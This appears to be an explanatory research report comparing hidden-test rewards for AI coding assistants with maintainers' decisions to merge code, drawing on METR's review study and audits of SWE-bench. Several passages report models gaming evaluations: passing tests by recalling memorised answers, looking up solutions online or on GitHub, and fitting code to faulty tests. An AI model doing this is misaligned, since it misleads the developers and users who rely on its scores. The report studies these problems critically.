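# Passing hidden tests and being accepted by programmers: how the two measures of AI-written code differ

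## What does a hidden-test reward measure, and what does a programmer decide?

AI coding assistants are language models that write and change computer programs at a person's request. The companies and researchers who build them very often use tests to tell good code from bad, both to rank models and to train new ones. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, so nobody has to read the code to find out whether it passes. For a function that calculates postage, one unit test might enter a parcel weight of 2 kilograms and check that the answer is 4.50, and another might enter a negative weight and check that the function reports an error.

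Hidden unit tests are tests that the assistant cannot see while it works. If it could see a test that expects 4.50 for a 2-kilogram parcel, it could write code that returns 4.50 for that weight and nonsense for every other. Some set-ups also have public tests, whose results the assistant may use while it works, and keep the hidden ones for the score. The results depend heavily on the tests being right. *COBALT* (2026), which presents a training method for code that a model revises over several turns, gives an example in which two of the four public tests were wrong. The model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests. After receiving one of the wrong public tests as feedback, the model changed its program to satisfy that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests.

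Reinforcement learning uses a score of this kind to train a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A terminal reward is a single number given at the end of the conversation or task, with none for the steps before it. If the reward comes from hidden tests, training moves the model toward code that passes those tests, regardless of what else the developers wanted from the code.

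Programmers who use AI coding assistants have to consider more than whether the code runs correctly, because they also have to read it, fit it into a larger program and maintain it. To show how far the two standards differ, this section examines one test-based reward and then what happens to a piece of code in a working project.

### Ten tests at the end of a conversation

*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of interactive coding sessions, distinguishes the many coding benchmarks that give the assistant a fixed request and let it work alone from those in which a simulated user replies to the assistant. ColBench (Collaborative Agent Benchmark) has a simulated user. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, built it at Meta and UC Berkeley to study training over several turns of conversation. One half covers web-page design, and the other covers backend programming, where each task is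 to write a single Python function of up to 50 lines.

At the start the assistant gets a high-level description and the function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. The details that matter are missing. A second language model plays the human. This simulated programmer can read the reference code, a finished function that the assistant is supposed to match, and it answers the assistant's questions briefly in plain language without writing any code. They have at most 10 rounds. Then the assistant submits its function, 10 hidden tests run, and the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. If $f$ is the submitted function, $g$ the reference and $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ the test inputs, the reward is roughly

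$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x_i) = g(x_i) \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhou and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write the reference functions, descriptions and tests, using excerpts of web text as inspiration. They kept only the tasks whose function passed its own tests, which left 10,000 for training and 1,000 for evaluation, and they inspected the evaluation tasks by hand. A reward of 1 therefore means that the assistant's function matches the output of one invented function on ten inputs. The researchers acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product, but they defend the fixed reference as a reasonable assumption that makes the scoring much more reliable. That seems fair, within limits, because this sort of training needs thousands of scored conversations (theirs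 used 15,000 recorded ones), and running ten tests takes little compute and gives the same result each time.

One of the evaluation tasks shows what the hidden-test reward measures. It asks for a function, `recognize_tribe`, that uses ancestral and demographic data to decide whether a government should recognise a tribe. The reference returns True if the ancestral data already mark the tribe as recognised. Otherwise, it returns True if any record in a list of demographic records has an ancestry figure of at least 0.25 and contains three required documents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, asked the simulated programmer three rounds of questions and learned the threshold, the names of the documents, and that existing recognition is enough. It also asked whether the demographic data included an "ancestry_ratio" and a list of documents, and the simulated programmer said they did. In the reference,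 though, the field is called "ancestry", and the data are a list of records rather than one record. GPT-4o wrote its function for one record, so the function would crash on any tribe without existing recognition.

Zhou and colleagues class this as a model jumping to conclusions, which is partly true, but the simulated programmer had also just confirmed a wrong guess. Either way, the answer is wrong and the reward is 0, the same as for an empty file. A programmer who read the function would see sound logic with a mistaken data format, which they could fix by adding a loop and renaming a field.

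The averages contain the same loss of detail. After training with the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passed 56.8% of the individual tests but passed all ten on only 40.4% of the tasks. The second figure is the pass rate, and it is the one that corresponds to the reward. The reward does respond to something real about collaboration, since GPT-4o's pass rate was 16.2% when it had to answer at once and 40.4% when it could ask questions. (These are models of 2024, and their scores are no guide to what current ones can do.)

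A terminal reward leaves open which question in a long conversation helped. The method, also named SWEET-RL, deals with this by training a critic, a second model that scores each turn. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher reward (+) and one with a lower reward (−), by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) \; - \; \beta \sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big).$$

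Here $A$ is the critic's score for a turn, $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the assistant's message and $c$ is the reference code, which is given only to the critic. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Minimising the expression raises the scores of turns in the better conversation and lowers the scores of turns in the worse one. The researchers then train the assistant to prefer messages that the critic ranks highly, which gives it far more detailed feedback. But the ten tests still determine which conversation counts as better, so the critic adds no new standard for good code.

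The score leaves out quite a lot. There is no codebase around the function, so it has no existing helper functions to duplicate, no house style to follow and no other code that calls it. The simulated programmer answers questions until the assistant submits, but never judges the finished function, edits it or decides to keep it. The length of the conversation doesn't affect the score either, up to the limit of 10 rounds. The assistant is instructed to be as concise as possible, but a function that passes after nine rambling rounds gets the same score of 1 as one that passes after two short rounds. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which compares simulated users on other agent tasks, similarly found that when users revealed too much information, agents asked fewer questions and still received the full reward.

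The score depends partly on what the simulated programmer happens to say. In Zhou and colleagues' example conversation with their trained model on the tribe task, the simulated programmer said in all four of its answers that it was unsure of the ancestry threshold, although the code it could read contained the value, 0.25. The trained model submitted a function with no threshold. When the untrained version of the same model attempted the task, the simulated programmer gave the 25% figure in its second answer.

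### Rewards that add something to the tests

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put more into the number. Their coding tasks come from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, and GPT-4o-mini plays the programmer. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \text{task score} \; - \; \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) \; + \; \text{judge's score}.$$

For coding, the task measure is the pass rate of the code at the end of the conversation. The middle term accounts for the user's time by penalizing the conversation's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With the value of $\lambda$ that Wu and colleagues chose for coding (0.0005), a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses half a point, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. The last term is another language model's rating of the conversation, between 0 and 1, for qualities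 such as engagement. To credit a clarifying question for its effect on later turns, Wu and colleagues simulate the conversation two turns ahead several times and average the rewards.

This reward is closer to a programmer's concerns than ten tests alone, because it penalizes wordiness. But the judge rates the conversation, and the code is scored only on whether it passes the tests. The parts of the reward can also improve at very different rates. In the variant that performed best on interactivity, the judge's rating on coding tasks rose from 22 to 52 out of 100, while the pass rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, who reported higher satisfaction and finished faster, but the participants were writing documents such as blog posts, and no programmer in the study accepted or refused code.

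Later work has rewarded smaller steps in the conversation, often while still using hidden tests to reward the final outcome. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on ColBench and rewarded each turn according to how much the user's reply changed the assistant's next message. They did this because their procedure learns by comparing five attempts at the same task, and early in training about a third of these groups on ColBench had identical rewards for all five attempts, leaving nothing to compare. Rewarding informative turns was evidently not enough without the tests, since a Qwen3-4B model trained only on that reward passed 34.5% of hidden tests, compared with 55.3% for the full method.

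Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, moved the training reward further from tests. They rewarded a question-asking model for questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could plausibly answer. It matched GPT-5 on the share of tasks where the final patch (a set of changes to existing code) passed all of the repository's tests, while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The patches in that experiment change a real codebase, as they do in *SWE-MILE* (2026), so the tests can at least catch a patch that breaks something elsewhere. *SWE-MILE* compares training methods for repository-scale work. One learns from the final outcome alone, and another mixes scores from a written rubric with a terminal reward from running the code.

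Researchers who train general-purpose assistants have tried rewards that don't use tests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses judge models, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries the simulated user's rating, averaged over the turns. In both cases the reward comes from a model rather than from a person who has to keep the result.

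### From reading to maintaining

In a working project, several people may make a series of decisions about a piece of code. Suppose a programmer at a records office asks for the tribe-recognition function and gets GPT-4o's version, which scored 0.

A programmer first reads the suggested code. The editor can log how long it was on her screen, say forty seconds, but not whether she was reading carefully or talking on the phone. She notices that the function expects one record where her system holds a list. She accepts the code anyway because the fix will take a minute, and the product records an acceptance. Then she adds a loop and renames a field. The product can measure these post-acceptance edits by comparing the current text with the text it inserted.

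When the function works, she commits it, saving a snapshot to the project's history. The history permanently records which lines are in the project, so anyone who knows which lines came from the assistant can later count how many survived. Next she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her changes to the shared project. A colleague reviews it and asks why the 25% threshold is written into the function when a settings file already holds it. The comment, the request for a change and the eventual approval are all recorded with dates. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, then merges the pull request. Half a year later the rules change, and somebody else has to understand the function well enough to alter it. That person may keep it, rewrite it or delete it.

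| Step | Decision | Signal that software can record |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Is this worth considering? | The code appeared; time on screen |
| Accept | Should it go into the file? | Acceptance or dismissal |
| Edit | What has to change? | Post-acceptance edits |
| Commit | Should it enter the project's history? | Share of the assistant's lines still present at the commit |
| Review | Is it ready for others to depend on? | Comments, requested changes, approvals, elapsed time |
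| Merge | Does the project want it? | Pull request merged or closed |
| Maintain | Should it stay as it is? | Later changes, reversals, share of lines present after, say, 90 days |

Real work does not always follow this sequence. A person working alone may skip review. When an assistant completes a whole task and opens the pull request itself, the first human decision comes at review, so reading, accepting and asking for edits all happen there. The editor or the assistant's maker usually keeps the records of the early signals, while the project's repository keeps the later ones. An ordinary commit does not record which lines a model wrote unless someone set that up in advance.

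For this one function, the hidden tests give 0, the product's log shows an acceptance, and the repository shows a merged pull request containing some of the assistant's lines. All three records are accurate because each measures something different, at a different time and on a slightly different version of the code.

### The gap as two probabilities

To compare the two standards at all, one has to fix what counts as acceptance. Take a patch exactly as the assistant proposed it, and name a person and a step: for instance, a maintainer deciding whether to merge. Call the patch *acceptable* if that person would keep it without changes, and *rejected* otherwise. The gap between the tests and the programmer then consists of two probabilities:

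- P(rejected | passes), the chance that the person turns down a patch that passed all the hidden tests
- P(acceptable | fails), the chance that the person would have kept a patch that failed at least one of them

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. An assistant writes 100 patches, the tests run on all of them, and a maintainer judges each one without knowing the test results.

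| Invented data | Acceptable | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all hidden tests | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fails at least one | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

From the first row, P(rejected | passes) = 20/50 = 40%. From the second, P(acceptable | fails) = 5/50 = 10%.

The tests and the maintainer disagree about 25 patches, of which 20 pass the tests but are rejected and 5 fail but are acceptable. Subtracting the 35 acceptable patches from the 50 that pass gives only 15, because the two kinds of mismatch partly cancel. To estimate whether a passing patch will be merged, a programmer needs P(rejected | passes), which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. P(passes | rejected) is 20 out of 65, or about 31%, and measures how often the tests let through a patch the maintainer does not want.

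The two mismatches have different causes. A patch that fails can still be acceptable if the tests require a detail that wasn't in the request, such as the exact wording of an error message. This is a false negative, because the patch does what the task was for. A patch that passes can be a false positive if the tests missed a bug, but it can also be correct and still unwelcome because it repeats code the project already has. More and better tests would help catch the bug, but not the repetition.

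The two probabilities depend on whose patches go into the table as well as on the test suite. Suppose further training on the same tests turned 20 of the 45 patches in the bottom-right cell into patches that pass but that the maintainer would still reject. The pass rate would rise from 50% to 70%, which would look like a large improvement on a leaderboard. But the maintainer would still want only 35 patches, and P(rejected | passes) would rise to 40/70, or about 57%.

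Whether edited code counts as acceptable can matter as much as the training. Under the strict definition above, GPT-4o's function counts as rejected because the programmer had to repair it. If "acceptable" includes code that a person would keep after a minute's work, the same function counts as failing but acceptable, and P(acceptable | fails) rises.

Filling in such a table requires patches that have both a test result and a human verdict. ColBench has tests but no human verdicts, while a deployed product gets plenty of human reactions but usually has no hidden tests for what its users asked for. The bottom row is harder to fill because someone has to spend time judging patches that have already failed the tests. A study that shows reviewers only the passing patches can estimate P(rejected | passes) but not P(acceptable | fails).

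## How often do programmers reject code that passes the tests?

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of well-known open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones without being told which were which. After correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the hidden tests.

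The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 coding tasks that AI companies have widely used to measure their models. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 Python projects with the human patch that resolved it. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and its patch has to pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second set passed both before and after, and is used to catch damage to the rest of the program.

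### The review

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from runs that the research institute Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the older version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 from OpenAI.

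The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where these projects normally handle pull requests, using private copies of the code in its historical state. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, wrote comments, and estimated the patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR removed stray debugging files from the patches beforehand and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. Both choices favour the models. Maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient as they went, but METR checked for this and found no sign of it.

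The counts per model add up to 265 patches that had passed the hidden tests, out of 296. The remainder, 31, matches the number of failing patches that METR had maintainers review. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every other failing patch.

### Correcting for noisy reviewers

A good patch can fail review because one maintainer objects to something another would accept. To measure this, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejections seem to have been over small remaining fixes, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable and about 85% of the human patches at 80% or higher.

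METR therefore expresses each model's result as a share of what human patches achieved:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{raw merge rate}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted merge rate is 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average across the five models, the pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the raw merge rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These gaps imply an average pass rate of about 58%, a raw merge rate of about 23%, and an adjusted merge rate of about 33%. The chance that a maintainer rejects a patch that passed is therefore about 60% based on the maintainers' actual decisions, and a little over 40% after the adjustment.

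Whether the correction is right depends on why the maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches. If the rejections were random, the maintainers would have rejected AI patches of the same quality just as often, and dividing by 0.68 is reasonable. But some of the old human patches may fall short of the projects' current standards, in which case the maintainers were right to reject them and the raw gap is closer to the truth. The correction may also be too small, because the human patches are already part of the projects and maintainers might have recognised some and accepted them with little scrutiny. Without that, the baseline would have been below 68% and the adjusted gap narrower.

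The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and across that range the adjusted gap goes from about 16 points to about 30. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. By that standard, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores. I trust the finding of a large gap much more than the figure of 24.2 points.

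### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Code quality" meant that the patch was verbose or ignored the project's standards, "breaks other code" meant that it caused damage elsewhere, and "core functionality" meant that it did not properly fix the issue. METR compared the mix of reasons across models. It also converted both kinds of score into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

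| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers | How its failures differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more successes than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more core functionality refusals |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Fewer test failures than 3.7 Sonnet, more refusals for code quality alone |
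| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mostly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, but GPT-5's code had considerably more quality problems. Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge was almost the same for both, because many of the patches that no longer failed the tests failed on quality instead. The time horizons are uncertain because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. METR relies only on the large difference between the two columns.

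Refusals for core functionality are harder to explain than refusals for style, because the tests are meant to catch broken behaviour. METR called them "a meaningful chunk" of the total, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. It's plausible that many of the functional complaints in METR's study were justified, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a similar problem without using maintainers. They studied 1,854 different patches that a small model had written for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. All the patches passed the tests. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the human fix but a different output on the patch.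 This strict rule catches only damage to behaviour that used to work, yet it still showed that 26% of the passing patches were wrong.

### Is the gap getting wider?

The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. This difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Without the correction for noisy reviewers, the difference is 15.5 points a year.

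The result also depends on which patches are included. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which removes GPT-5, the estimated widening of the gap fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 adjusted points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest, but its trend varied. It widened by more than 20 points a year in both Sphinx and pytest, and appeared to narrow in scikit-learn, though that estimate is noisy. METR calls its evidence for a widening gap weak, which seems right because the trend is based on five models.

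Even if the gap between the pass rate and the raw merge rate is really widening in percentage points, passing patches may not be getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accepted 40% of passing patches. If the pass rate rose from 30% to 60%, the raw merge rate would rise from 12% to 24%, and the gap would double from 18 points to 36. METR's averages look roughly like this. The two yearly differences imply that the pass rate grew by about 28 points a year and the raw merge rate by about 13, a little under half as much, while the raw merge rate averaged about two fifths of the pass rate. There is little sign that maintainers were rejecting a growing share of passing patches.

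### One attempt, no automated checks, models of 2025

Each model had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after review, and many of the 47 human patches were presumably revised this way. A model's patch counted as rejected even if it needed only one round of comments. The study therefore estimates how often a model's first draft is ready to merge. It doesn't measure how often a programmer and an assistant working together would produce a patch that could be merged. METR says it is not claiming a basic limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

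The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, such as tests and linting (a scan for style errors and common mistakes), because these no longer worked on the old versions of the code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The missing checks might have made the maintainers more cautious, but they reviewed the human patches under the same conditions, so the correction should account for part of this effect. There is also some evidence that passing the checks wouldn't have settled whether a patch was accepted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, asked how readily they would accept, without requesting more explanation, changes that had passed the automated checks. For all eight types of change, more respondents rated the AI-written version below the human one than above it. For refactoring (restructuring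 code without changing what it does), 146 rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher. However, these respondents knew which changes were AI-written, while METR's maintainers at most guessed.

The most obvious limit is the age of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and coding models have improved a lot since then. Joel Becker, a METR researcher on the study, argued in remarks reported by The Decoder that even a tenfold shortfall closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. He may well be right, but he is assuming that the ability to write mergeable code grows about as fast as the ability to pass tests, and the results from the five models in the study give no particular support for that.

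No one seems to have published a repeat of METR's review with models from 2026. Merge rates in live projects cover newer models, but there are usually no hidden test results to compare them with. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and specified what they would require before merging a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them does not pass and scores zero. Others, such as readability, only affect the score.

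When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an October 2026 score of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100 hardest tasks, taken from Cognition's own data. That score is from version 1.1 of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online. The scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, and Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0.

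These scores suggest that 2026 models still fall well short of maintainers' written standards on hard tasks but are improving. They can't be read as merge rates, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and no maintainer reviews the individual patches. Software applies the criteria instead, including a language model that judges code quality. A passing patch can also score below 100%, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score. FrontierCode has no counterpart to METR's 47 human patches, so it is hard to know what a good human contributor would score. Repeating METR's study with current models would answer the question much more directly, and it shouldn't need many reviewers, since four were enough the first time.

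### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient, rejecting patches that are valid. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that fails the tests, so its estimate of the gap depends on how often this happens. METR considered the assumption fair for two reasons. Human engineers had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that reject valid fixes, and when maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue (3.7%).

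OpenAI organised that screening in 2024, with three engineers checking each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the task description that the screening had missed.

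In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that the task never mentioned. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to produce diagrams that take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which exists only because the original programmer chose to write a function with that name. A patch that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function crashes the tests before they start. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features the task didn't describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

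OpenAI also found that some models could pass such tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection with longer tasks.

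OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when it published a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Separately, engineers judged 249 of the flagged tasks broken, or 34.1% of all the public tasks, with five engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

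The percentages from the two audits have different denominators, so they don't show that SWE-bench Verified is twice as bad as SWE-bench Pro. The 30% for SWE-bench Pro is a share of the full public set. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are more common among such tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and nobody audited the other 362. Even 16% is above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for the whole collection.

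The second audit also counts a task as broken if its tests check too little, so that incomplete patches pass. Engineers picked this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models reached a pass rate of 80.3% although only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, and tests that check too little help to explain how.

Later work on SWE-bench Pro gives different totals again. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision that drew on 119 publicly reported problem tasks and changed 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a more thorough cleaning that repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together two thirds of the original set. It counts weak tests and faulty software environments as defects, as well as unfair tests, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging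 the tasks.

Adding more tests can catch wrong patches but can also reject correct ones. The SWE-ABS project strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests to catch wrong patches that the original tests had missed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) re-examined 60 patches that passed the original tests and failed the strengthened ones. Eight of the 60 were correct, and seven of those eight failed because the new test required a detail that the issue had never specified, such as a helper function's name or the text of a message.

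### What this does to METR's estimate

Flawed tests do not affect METR's figure for the share of passing patches that maintainers reject, because maintainers reviewed those patches directly. Unfair tests can change the 24.2-point gap, because it compares all the patches that pass with all the patches that maintainers would merge, including any that fail the tests.

OpenAI's audit makes METR's first reason, the earlier human screening, much less reassuring. The direct check on 27 issues is still some evidence, but it is small, and METR notes that it did not select those patches at random. With one case in 27, the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 19%.

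About 42% of the models' attempts failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of those, the adjusted gap shrinks from 24 points to about 22, and METR got similar results from its own version of this calculation. If they would have accepted 19%, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. They would have to accept about 39% of the failing patches to eliminate it.

The real share is probably lower than 39%. The audit's 59.4% can't be used directly here because it counts tasks, and many of the patches submitted for a task with an unfair test are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues switched off the unfair checks on 20 of their training tasks and reran the failing patches, and 30% of them passed. If 60% of failures were on tasks with unfair tests and 30% of those patches were actually fine, that would be 18% of all failures, and maintainers might still reject some of those patches for style.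 This estimate combines different models and different collections of tasks, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the adjusted gap could be about half as large as METR reported and would probably not disappear.

The problem is likely to be worse for stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most of METR's tasks, including many with fair tests. A model that solves nearly every solvable task fails mainly where the tests are unfair, so a larger share of its failures should be acceptable patches. METR used a single rate for all five models because its sample was too small to estimate one for each. Repeating the study with 2026 models would require maintainers to review a random sample of the failures.

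### Checking the tasks before training on them

Unfair tests do more harm in training than in a ranking, since the model learns from each wrong reward. Alibaba's Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen language models, makes training tasks from GitHub pull requests on a large scale. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team tried to remove bad tasks before training. Its pipeline confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. This shows that a solution can earn the reward, but a different correct fix might still fail the tests.

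The Qwen Team built a judge to catch flawed tasks, such as those with instructions that refer to a private Slack discussion, or with tests that require the output to reproduce a typo from the original code. The judge is a language model that works as an agent inside the task's software environment, where it can read the project's files, run commands and inspect the tests. In some versions it also sees the human fix. It checks whether the instructions are clear enough for somebody to do the task and whether the tests match the instructions. A vote across several runs decides the result.

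The team compared the judge with human annotators. On whether the instructions were clear, the version that saw worked examples and the human fix had a precision of 100% (the annotators agreed with every positive verdict) and a recall of 83% (it found 83% of the cases the annotators marked positive). Judging whether the tests matched the instructions was harder, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 87%. The judge is useful for filtering a large collection, but it makes a fair number of errors about whether tests match instructions, which is the question that matters most here.

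The team sorted tasks by how often a Qwen model solved them and found a much larger share of bad tasks among those it never solved. A task that looks very difficult may just have tests that nobody could pass by following the instructions. The team then trained an internal Qwen model with and without the filter. The model trained with the filter did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. But because bad tasks are more common among the unsolved ones, the filter also makes the training set easier, and the comparison can't separate the effect of easier tasks from that of fairer tests.

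Zhang and colleagues had two families of language models examine every relevant check in 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. They counted a check as unfair only if it had failed an alternative fix that an AI agent wrote and judged reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the tasks had a check that rejects correct fixes. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, with three runs of each. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro V2. The gain is modest, since individual runs from the two groups overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both benchmarks, every audited run improved more than every original run.

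They also tested the common shortcut of dropping tasks that the model never solves. On average, this brought no gain over the original tasks, even though 74% of the never-solved tasks had unfair tests, compared with 20% of those solved some of the time. As in *InfoPO*, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards, so the never-solved tasks with unfair tests had mostly been wasting computing time. The shortcut left in the tasks with unfair tests that the model sometimes passed, and these still supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts it learned from. The audit removed those tasks, but it also gave the model never-solved tasks whose tests a correct fix could pass. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which of the two changes produced the higher scores.

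One of the unfair tasks that the model sometimes passed comes from the data library pandas. The model has to add a warning that a certain kind of input will stop being supported. The task description does not give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact original sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every attempt added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and got the reward, while four failed only because they phrased it differently. Training on that group pushes the model toward guessing or remembering a sentence, which no user asked for.

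Both teams measured success with the hidden tests of other benchmarks, and neither asked maintainers to review the patches. It is therefore unknown whether models trained on fairer tests also write code that more maintainers would merge.

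## What do programmers look for that tests leave out?

Two patches that produce the same results get the same score from hidden tests, even if one is four times as long, repeats code the project already has and comes with no documentation. The maintainers in METR's 2026 study put most such faults under "code quality". A smaller METR study from 2025 graded them separately.

### Fifteen patches, fault by fault

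In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a library of general-purpose JavaScript functions, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The hidden tests were the ones they had written for the same changes.

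The model passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then picked one attempt per task at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand. They left out attempts in which the model had found the human solution on GitHub. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
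|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few accompanying tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

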